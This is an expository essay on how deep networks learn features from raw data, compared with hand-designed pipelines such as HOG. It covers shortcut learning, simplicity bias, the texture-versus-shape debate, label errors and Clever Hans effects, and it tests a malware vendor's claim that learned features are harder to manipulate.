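# Learning features from raw data, and whether learned features can be manipulated

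## From hand-designed features to features learned from raw data

In machine learning, a feature is a function that takes an input and returns a number. For example, it might take a photograph and return a measure of how furry the animal in it is, or take a computer program and count its requests to the operating system. Classifiers use numbers like these to sort inputs into classes. For decades people wrote the functions by hand, a practice called feature engineering. Deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly do without it. They start from raw pixels, bytes or text and learn the functions during training. End-to-end learning means training one model from raw input to final output, with no hand-designed features in between.

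Learned features brought large gains in accuracy. Some people have concluded from this that learning also removes the mistakes people make when they choose features, and that it makes a system harder to fool. Comparing a system that uses hand-designed features with one that uses learned features helps in assessing these conclusions.

### An older pipeline: histograms of edge directions

The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) is a good example of the older approach. Dalal and Triggs (2005) designed it in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* to find people in photographs. They based it on the idea that outlines carry most of the information needed to detect a person. A standing person produces long, roughly vertical edges and a curve at the head and shoulders, whatever the colour of their coat.

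The program starts at each pixel by subtracting the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, then does the same with the neighbours above and below. These two differences make up the image gradient. If they are 40 and 30, the gradient has a magnitude of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and a direction of about 37 degrees, which indicates a fairly strong edge at right angles to that direction. In a colour picture, the program computes a gradient for each of the red, green and blue channels and keeps the one with the largest magnitude.

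Next the program divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell gets a histogram with nine bins for direction, each 20 degrees wide, and every pixel splits its magnitude between the two bins nearest its direction. The pixel above would add about 33 to the bin centred on 30 degrees and about 17 to the one centred on 50. The histogram records the total edge strength in each direction but drops most of the information about where in the cell the edges lay. Last, the program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two and rescales each block by its contrast, so that a person in shade gives much the same numbers as a person in sunlight. An image of 64 by 128 pixels has 7 × 15 = 105 blocks, each contributing 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, for a total of 3,780 features.

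A linear classifier then multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and detects a person if the sum exceeds a threshold. An algorithm fits those weights to labelled examples, so the older pipeline does learn from data, but only after someone has chosen the features. No choice of weights can recover information that the histograms discard, such as most of the colour.

Dalal and Triggs studied how each stage affected performance, and found that fine-scale gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and good contrast normalisation all mattered. Their features clearly beat the existing ones at detecting people. The features separated the classes almost perfectly on MIT's pedestrian database, so Dalal and Triggs built a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images of people.

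But a new task may call for new features, which somebody has to think of. In 2012 the annual competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, included a task of telling dog breeds apart. A team from the University of Jena reasoned that the head is the easiest part of a dog to find reliably. It had no labelled heads to train a detector on, so it wrote a rule to find circles that could be eyes and noses, then look for three that form a triangle. The team reported that the rule found a large fraction of the heads. It failed on dark fur, in bad light, and when the head was out of the picture.

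### A network trained from pixels to label

*Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), a review in *Nature*, uses the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, to show why a linear classifier needs more than raw pixels. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, on similar backgrounds, may match closely. No weighted sum of pixels can group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. The classifier needs an earlier stage that responds to the small differences that matter and ignores the large ones that don't. A person designs this stage in the HOG pipeline, but in a deep network it is a stack of layers whose parameters are set by training.

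AlexNet made the approach famous and illustrates all its parts, though the network is tiny by present standards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, describes it in detail. The network's input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The researchers resized and cropped the pictures, varied the training copies a little, and subtracted the training set's average from each pixel, but did no other preprocessing.

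The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of 11 × 11 × 3 weights that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. One filter therefore computes one feature at many positions. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on through five layers, called convolutional layers. In the two layers after those, every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input.

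The list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its layers is its representation of that input at that layer. In AlexNet the last layer before the output gives 4,096 numbers. Call that list h. The readout, the final step, turns h into a prediction. For each of 1,000 classes k it computes a score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

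p(k) = exp(score(k)) / [exp(score(1)) + … + exp(score(1000))]

Here w(k) is a list of 4,096 weights for class k, and b(k) is a constant. This is a linear classifier, like the one at the end of the HOG pipeline, but its input features are now learned from raw data rather than designed by hand.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and that measure is the loss. For AlexNet the loss on one picture is −log p(correct class). A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9. If it gives the right class a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss in small steps. For every weight w in the network, the training program works out how fast the loss L would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

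w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient here is taken over the weights, unlike HOG's gradient, which is taken over positions in the picture. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the first layer. With a few refinements to the basic rule, Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted AlexNet's 60 million weights on batches of 128 pictures. They made about 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures, or about 840,000 steps, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

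The loss includes only the probability of the right label, with no term for edges, fur or eyes. Yet the first-layer filters started as random numbers and became detectors of edges and stripes at various angles and widths, along with some coloured blobs. These learned filters are quite similar to the first stage of HOG. According to LeCun and colleagues, features in higher layers typically respond to arrangements of edges, then parts of objects, then whole objects.

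To see what the 4,096 numbers had captured, Krizhevsky and colleagues took several test pictures and searched the training set for the pictures with the closest representations. They found dogs for a dog and elephants for an elephant, in a variety of poses, even though the pictures were generally not close pixel by pixel. On ordinary photographs, then, distance in the representation follows the content of a picture much better than distance in pixels does. Because the readout receives only h, two very different pictures with the same h get the same label.

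Networks learn features from text in a similar way. A network that learns to predict the next word gives each word a list of numbers, and no expert specifies what the numbers should stand for. LeCun and colleagues report that in networks trained on news stories, the lists for Tuesday and Wednesday are very similar, as are those for Sweden and Norway.

### How learned features overtook designed ones

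Researchers had wanted to replace hand-designed features with trainable ones since the earliest days of pattern recognition. Several groups discovered backpropagation independently during the 1970s and 1980s, and by the late 1990s a system built around a convolutional network was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. But according to LeCun and colleagues, most people in computer vision and speech recognition had by then given up on neural networks. They thought that learning useful multistage feature extractors with little prior knowledge was infeasible, and that gradient descent would get stuck in poor solutions. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

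Speech came round first. A deep network set a record on a small-vocabulary benchmark in 2009, and by 2012 its descendants were running on Android phones. Vision followed with the ImageNet competition of 2012. Entrants had about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per test picture; an error meant that none of the five was right. These are the best results of the leading teams, from ImageNet's official list:

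| Team | Features | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (AlexNet), extra training data | learned from pixels | 15.3% |
| SuperVision (AlexNet), supplied data only | learned from pixels | 16.4% |
| ISI, Tokyo | SIFT, CSIFT, LBP, GIST | 26.2% |
| Oxford | SIFT, colour statistics | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | SIFT, colour | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | colour descriptors | 29.6% |

The abbreviations refer to hand-designed descriptions of image patches or whole images. SIFT, like HOG, builds on histograms of edge directions. The error rates of three groups using hand-designed features were within a percentage point of one another, and the network's was about ten points lower. According to ImageNet's own analysis, the network beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so a handful of easy ones can't account for the gap.

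People usually quote error rates of 15.3% for the network and 26.2% for the runner-up, but this slightly overstates the network's advantage because the lower figure relied on extra training pictures. A fairer figure is 16.4%, which comes from averaging the predictions of five networks. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers. Krizhevsky and colleagues report 18.2% for a single network, still eight points below the runner-up. They measured this on a validation set, where they found error rates nearly identical to those on the test set.

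Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that, with enough data and computation, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. They call the labelled data set that Fei-Fei Li's group had built the essential missing ingredient. Once enough data and computation were available, the field changed quickly. By 2015, better hardware and deeper networks had cut the error by a further factor of three.

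In their 2015 *Nature* review, LeCun and colleagues wrote that the key aspect of deep learning is that its layers of features "are not designed by human engineers" but learned through a general-purpose procedure. Designing good features by hand takes skill and knowledge of the domain, and a method that needs little of either can easily take advantage of more data and faster computers. This argument is about labour and accuracy, and it does not depend on whether anyone is trying to fool the system.

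### The claim in its commercial form

Deep Instinct, a company founded in 2015 that sells malware detection based on deep learning, made a bolder case for learned features than academics did. In *Deep Learning & Cybersecurity* (2020), the company argued that hand-picked features are limited by the researcher's knowledge and use only a fraction of the data. It gave the example of a dog detector that relies on fur colour and the proportions of ears, eyes and nose, and mistakes cats for dogs. It wrote that deep learning bypasses feature engineering "and these possibilities for error".

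Eli David, the company's co-founder and at the time its chief technology officer, had added attackers to the argument in a 2017 World Economic Forum article, *How an artificial brain could help us outsmart hackers*. David explained that traditional machine learning first converts a file into a list of features, such as the important calls it makes to the operating system, whereas a deep network takes in the raw bytes. Even thousands of features represent only a fraction of those bytes, so David argued that malware authors can easily mutate a file until a feature-based detector misses it.

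In an interview with the conference organiser RE-WORK, David described the company's trained network as "highly resilient to changes and mutations". David also said that the company deliberately alters each file by tens of per cent during training. So by the company's own account, some of the resilience comes from how it trains the network, not only from using raw bytes.

These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, and as evidence about how well the product works they count for little. They are useful because they put the whole case in one place. It contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

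1. Nobody has to specify the features. Deep Instinct (2018) put it this way on its blog: there is no need for manual feature engineering, because the network learns useful features from millions of raw files. The way to check is to look at how people build such systems and list what they still decide.
2. Learned features predict better. David reported higher detection rates and fewer false alarms than traditional machine learning, from benchmarks that the article did not name. The test is accuracy on the same fresh data, which is what the 2012 competition measured for photographs. Executable files could turn out differently.
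3. Learned features are harder to manipulate. Here the test needs an adversary: give an attacker the same freedom against both kinds of system and count how often each one fails.

The 2012 results measure only accuracy on pictures from the web, which nobody had altered to mislead a classifier. David argues instead that a detector that reads every byte resists manipulation because it leaves an attacker nothing unexamined to change. But the detector learns its weights in training, and it can read a byte without giving it the right weight.

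## How training decides which features a network uses

The loss of a classifier like AlexNet depends only on the probability it assigns to the correct label, so training reinforces any feature that raises this probability on the training images. The feature can come from the object or its surroundings, and it may be one that people wouldn't recognise or that doesn't predict the label in images taken later or in another country.

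### Shape against background

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with equally many pictures of each. Its representation contains two features. A shape feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training pictures, and a background feature, which registers water or land, agrees in 95%. Suppose too that the errors are independent given the label, so that an odd-looking duck is no more likely than any other duck to be standing on land. Write s = +1 when the shape points to a waterbird and s = −1 when it points to a landbird, and define b in the same way for the background. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible average loss comes from these log-odds:

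ln [p(waterbird) / p(landbird)] = ln(0.90/0.10) · s + ln(0.95/0.05) · b = 2.20 s + 2.94 b

A linear readout can represent this formula exactly, and with enough pictures gradient descent moves its two weights towards 2.20 and 2.94.

The features agree on 86% of the pictures, and the network gives their shared answer a probability of 99.4%. On the other 14%, the network always chooses the background's answer, because the background's weight of 2.94 is larger than the shape's 2.20. It gives that answer a probability of 68%. The shape feature never changes a decision, but it still gets a large weight because it makes the probabilities more accurate, lowering the average loss from 0.20 with the background alone to 0.12 with both.

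The network correctly classifies 95% of new pictures from the same source. In photographs of the same species at a zoo, water and land occur at random. The network still follows the background whenever it conflicts with the shape, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape feature alone would give 90%. Its average loss rises to 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 of a network that gives every picture even odds, because it gives some wrong answers with 99.4% confidence.

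The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Gradient descent has not malfunctioned, because no rule that uses only these two features gets more than 95% of the training pictures right.

ImageNet contains many spurious correlations that a network could use to classify images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of its butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding it.

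### Features that are easy to extract

The bird example starts with two finished features. A real network builds its features during training, and some are harder to build than others. Gradient descent tends to find simple functions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. People often cite this bias as a reason networks work well on new data, but it can also lead networks to rely on shortcuts.

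Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the bias toward simple features can get. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of cuts along a number line needed to separate the two classes. Classes that alternate in five stripes, for example, need four cuts. Each example consisted of 50 numbers, each a feature that was enough to predict the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut, and the other 49 were arranged in stripes. After training, they shuffled the values of a feature among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 others had no effect on the predictions and almost none on the scores used to make them.

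The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to use the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In those tests the simple feature was as good as the others, so Shah and colleagues made it worse. It now predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each striped feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and stayed at about 95% accuracy. Without that feature, networks of the same sizes reached 100% on the same amount of data. Changing the learning rate and other training settings did not help, though Shah and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a fix. The data are artificial,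 with a sharp gap in complexity between features, so the results show that the effect can be extreme, but not how large it usually is.

The loss partly explains which features a network uses. For a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, the derivative with respect to that class's score is p − 1. The gradient on that score therefore shrinks in size from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a feature learned early gives most training pictures a high p, little gradient remains for learning harder features.

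Which features a network learns early depends on its state before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained linear classifiers, or decoders, on the representations of untrained networks and found that these already carry a good deal of information about colour, shape and texture. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, the trained network represented the one that had been easier to decode before training much more strongly. Sometimes the other became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

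Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would favor an easy feature over a more reliable one. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half the digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half carried a difficult feature that required a nonlinear computation and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

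This is a different failure from the one in the bird example, where the background was the better predictor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two causes. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They compare each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

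shortcut bias = reliance of the network on the shortcut − reliance of the optimal classifier on it

A bias of zero means the network uses the shortcut only as much as the statistics justify, as the bird classifier does. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little bias. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and more layers increased it. They also analyzed very wide two-layer networks mathematically and found no availability bias in the linear case and some in the nonlinear one.

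They repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. An 18-layer image network relied too much on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so a network could follow the background in the bird example even if the percentages were reversed, with shape at 95% and background at 90%.

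*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label rose, so availability and predictivity are not entirely separate in practice.

### What a representation contains and what the readout uses

A network that ignores a feature in its answers may still have computed it. If so, replacing the readout may be enough to make the network use the feature, which takes minutes, while retraining the whole network can take days.

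How much of a network's representation a feature takes up is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last layer before the output, and its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Someone who plotted the two main directions of variation would see only the easy feature and could conclude that the network had learned nothing else.

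Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the unused feature directly, using Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine photographs of birds with photographs of places. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures put a bird on the wrong background, so the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in the example above. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and measured its accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. Its accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Another copy, trained without any mismatched pictures, scored 38.4% on the original test pictures and 94% on grey. Both had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey, which scored 95.5%.

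As a remedy, Kirichenko and colleagues kept every layer except the readout and trained a new one on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the original training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the label in that data. Retraining on balanced data works the same way in the bird example. When the background agrees with the label half the time, its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the shape keeps its weight of 2.20. Accuracy is then 90% both at the original source and in the zoo.

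The method also helped a network predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1% of the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller on two text tasks. In one, a network had to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "no" and "never" served as the shortcut. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

These results change how to read the experiments of Shah and colleagues, because a network that relies on a simple feature has often also learned the harder one but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues built similar stacked pictures and got the same failure, with 0% accuracy on the worst group when the simple digit predicted the training label perfectly. But a new readout could recover the harder feature well when the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much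 worse with cars and trucks, unless a few training pictures broke the correlation. Hermann and Lampinen found cases where even nonlinear decoders could barely recover a difficult feature that the network was not using.

Retraining the readout also has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. Someone also has to suspect that the network is relying on the background before they can assemble pictures in which the background is balanced.

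### Do image networks rely on texture or shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) challenged the idea that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise things by their shape, and started a debate that is still going on. LeCun and colleagues had described features that build up from edges to parts to whole objects, which suggests recognition by shape.

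They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The ingredients were 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 conflict pictures in 16 everyday categories. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score leaves out answers that match neither cue:

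shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50 classified the image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people classified it as a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues traced networks' bias toward texture to the training data. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for the full network. Local detail is often enough to classify ImageNet pictures, so minimizing the loss puts limited pressure on a network to learn overall shape. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. The patch network's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on these pictures.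 The full network, trained on them, reached a shape bias of 81% with no change to its architecture. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its first guess was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard version.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the method. First, the texture in the conflict pictures carried other information, including colour and pieces of contour. Second, the texture covered the whole picture while the shape covered only the object, which favours texture because a convolutional network adds up evidence from everywhere in the picture. Third, the icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

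*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with the shape-bias score. The score is a ratio, so a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% scores the same as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. Low accuracy is a real concern because the conflict pictures are hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their labels, the answer matched the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The published ratios therefore describe a minority of the answers that networks would normally give.

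Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with a suppression test, which weakens one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. To remove global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They removed much of the texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures altered in these ways. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

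| | No texture | No global shape | No local shape | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% | 85.9% |
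| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% when shuffling tiles of the picture removed local shape. This is evidence against the network recognising objects by texture alone, because the shuffled tiles keep their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. People kept 76% without local shape. Two newer networks, a ResNet50 with modern training and ConvNeXtV2, kept 62% and 65%, so better training can considerably reduce the dependence, though MobileNetV3 shows that it does not always do so. Some of the improvement may come from modern training resembling the test, since it often hides parts of pictures. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, which could hurt a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

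There is also the question of dose. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. If one treatment is so much harsher than the other, the accuracy losses don't reveal which kind of information the network needs more. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on one scale. They computed a fixed set of hand-designed features for every picture and measured how well these separated the 16 categories:

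J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(treated pictures) / J(untouched pictures)

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to remove texture and warped them, rather than cutting them up, to remove shape. When both changes damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

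This fixes a real flaw, but it does not establish whether networks rely more on texture or local shape. Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. In Jiang and colleagues' pilot test, one of the two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value under blur, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost shape. The damage scale also depends on which hand-designed features go into it. For now, the ranking of texture and local shape changes with the treatment. The evidence that networks depend on small-scale detail is stronger. The patch network did well on ImageNet using only such detail, and the standard ResNet50 failed when shuffling disrupted that detail.

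The bird classifier helps explain why such tests can disagree about the same network. A conflict test would give it a background bias of 100%, since the background decides every conflict. In a suppression test that painted all the backgrounds grey, its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 90%, which looks like mild dependence. Random backgrounds would reduce it to 50%. A conflict test measures which feature has more influence, and a suppression test measures how accurate the network is without a feature. How much accuracy the network loses in use depends on whether the feature is missing or misleading.

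Two recent papers that seem to point in opposite directions measured different things. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still mostly follow texture on conflict pictures, and that adding guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a newer family of networks and reports shape-based processing in most of them. It used probes, small classifiers that read information out of a representation, to tell objects from their surroundings. In several models the probes worked just as well after the researchers randomised the textures. This is evidence about what the representation contains, but it doesn't show how much weight a readout gives to shape when it names the object.

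### Fragility without an attacker

A feature can fail even when nobody is trying to fool the network. This happens when its link with the label depends on circumstances that later change, such as the camera's position or the site, and the readout gives the feature enough weight for the change to matter. Later sections cover small changes that an attacker chooses.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens, which differed between hospitals, rather than on signs of the disease. A test on new X-rays from the same hospitals would not expose this, because the tokens would still predict the label.

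The image changes that harm a network's performance vary by field. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on aerial and satellite images, removing texture hurt performance much more than it did for the same architecture trained on everyday photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets they tried. A new scanner or a different dye could plausibly cause some of the same loss, even if a doctor would hardly notice the change.

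More training data is the obvious remedy, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when it should help. They treat learning as compression. A network acts as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = L + N · D

L is the length of the rule's description, which is small for a simple rule. D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule's predictions are imperfect, so it is small for an accurate rule. N is the number of examples. Suppose a colour rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 6,000 bits and needs 0.1. The colour rule has the smaller total, L + ND, until N reaches (6,000 − 1,000) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 12,500. Beyond that, the shape rule has the smaller total.

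Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large. The colour of the ink was a simple shortcut. As the theory predicts, networks used the colour when they had few examples and the shape of the digit when they had more. In another version, the clue was a watermark, drawn from a bank of patterns that differed between groups of pictures. It predicted the label better than the shape did but took many examples to learn. Networks in that version relied on shape most at an intermediate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks when they had more. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The digits are much tidier than real photographs, in which many features partly predict the label and blend into one another.

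If the theory carries over, training on more pictures from the same few hospitals could make a network stop using a crude shortcut and later start using a subtle one. By contrast, when training pictures come from more varied places, a simple shortcut predicts the label less well, and the network needs fewer examples before it switches to the shape.

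## Where human choices remain in an end-to-end system

The people who train an end-to-end system still decide what to record and collect, what the labels mean, how to vary the examples during training, which architecture and loss to use, and how to turn the input into numbers. For example, whoever trains a network on chest X-rays decides which hospitals to collect them from, and that choice affects which features the network learns. Deep Instinct argued that a system without feature engineering avoids the errors that come with feature engineering, but all of these remaining decisions can go wrong too.

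### Labels

The loss falls when a network gives a high probability to the label in the training set, whether or not that label is right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how often labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. They first used confident learning, an algorithm that flags an example when a trained model gives its label a low probability. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

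Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, the algorithm flagged 5,440, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of the set. Error rates across the datasets averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag. Some errors came from the labelling scheme rather than carelessness. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, but in 597 of the 2,916 cases most workers saw both the labelled object and the one the algorithm proposed.

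Larger networks reproduced the labelling mistakes more often. On the mislabelled pictures that the workers could correct, they scored higher than smaller networks against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones. Labellers confuse some classes more than others, so a network with enough parameters can learn these confusions along with the task. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet as a whole, but ResNet-18 would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled pictures had risen by 6%.

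Newer audits have found similar problems elsewhere. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports clear errors in four standard data sets for locating objects in pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that choosing test pictures that models fail on also selects for wrong labels, since a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled picture is counted as failing.

### Artefacts in the pictures

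Pictures can be misleading even when their labels are right. Pascal VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object classes, took its photographs from Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that a program collected them automatically and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. About a fifth of them had one.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that a classifier was using the mark as evidence of a horse. They used a method that divides the classifier's score for a picture among its pixels. In heatmaps of the horse pictures, the pixels' shares were concentrated on the mark in the lower left corner. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the mark from a horse picture, and its answer changed from car to horse when they pasted the mark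 onto a picture of a sports car.

That classifier was a linear model on top of SIFT, the hand-designed descriptors that the losing teams used in the 2012 ImageNet competition. A deep network tested on the same pictures, by contrast, gave nearly the same answer with or without the mark. The benchmark's test pictures carried the mark too, so its scores did not reveal this difference. On horses, the older system had an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%. The comparison does not show that learned features are immune, since the network had first trained on ImageNet's much larger and more varied collection, which Lapuschkin and colleagues think helped it.

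The network had its own flaw, caused by the preprocessing. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by copying the edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in the sky, this produced smooth blue bands, which the network learned to treat as partial evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the space with random noise instead lowered its aeroplane scores sharply. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this flaw when they looked through heatmaps by hand, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

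Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. It also occurs outside image classification; the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives anomaly detection as an example.

### Augmentation, architecture and objective

Data augmentation means altering the training examples in ways that should not change the label. A popular form for pictures is the random crop, which cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and stretches it to the standard size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that random crops teach networks to rely on texture, so they trained the same networks on crops from the centre instead.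 ResNet-50's shape bias on conflict pictures rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the other three architectures they tried.

They then kept the random crops but made them larger, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. The shape bias reached 62.2%. The share of all answers that matched the shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the increase was not just an effect of the ratio. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. A preprocessing step that many people considered routine had therefore pushed networks towards texture, and a developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have kept it. Later work has complicated the division into shape and texture, but Burgert and colleagues' comparison of standard and modern training also indicates that the training recipe has a large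 effect.

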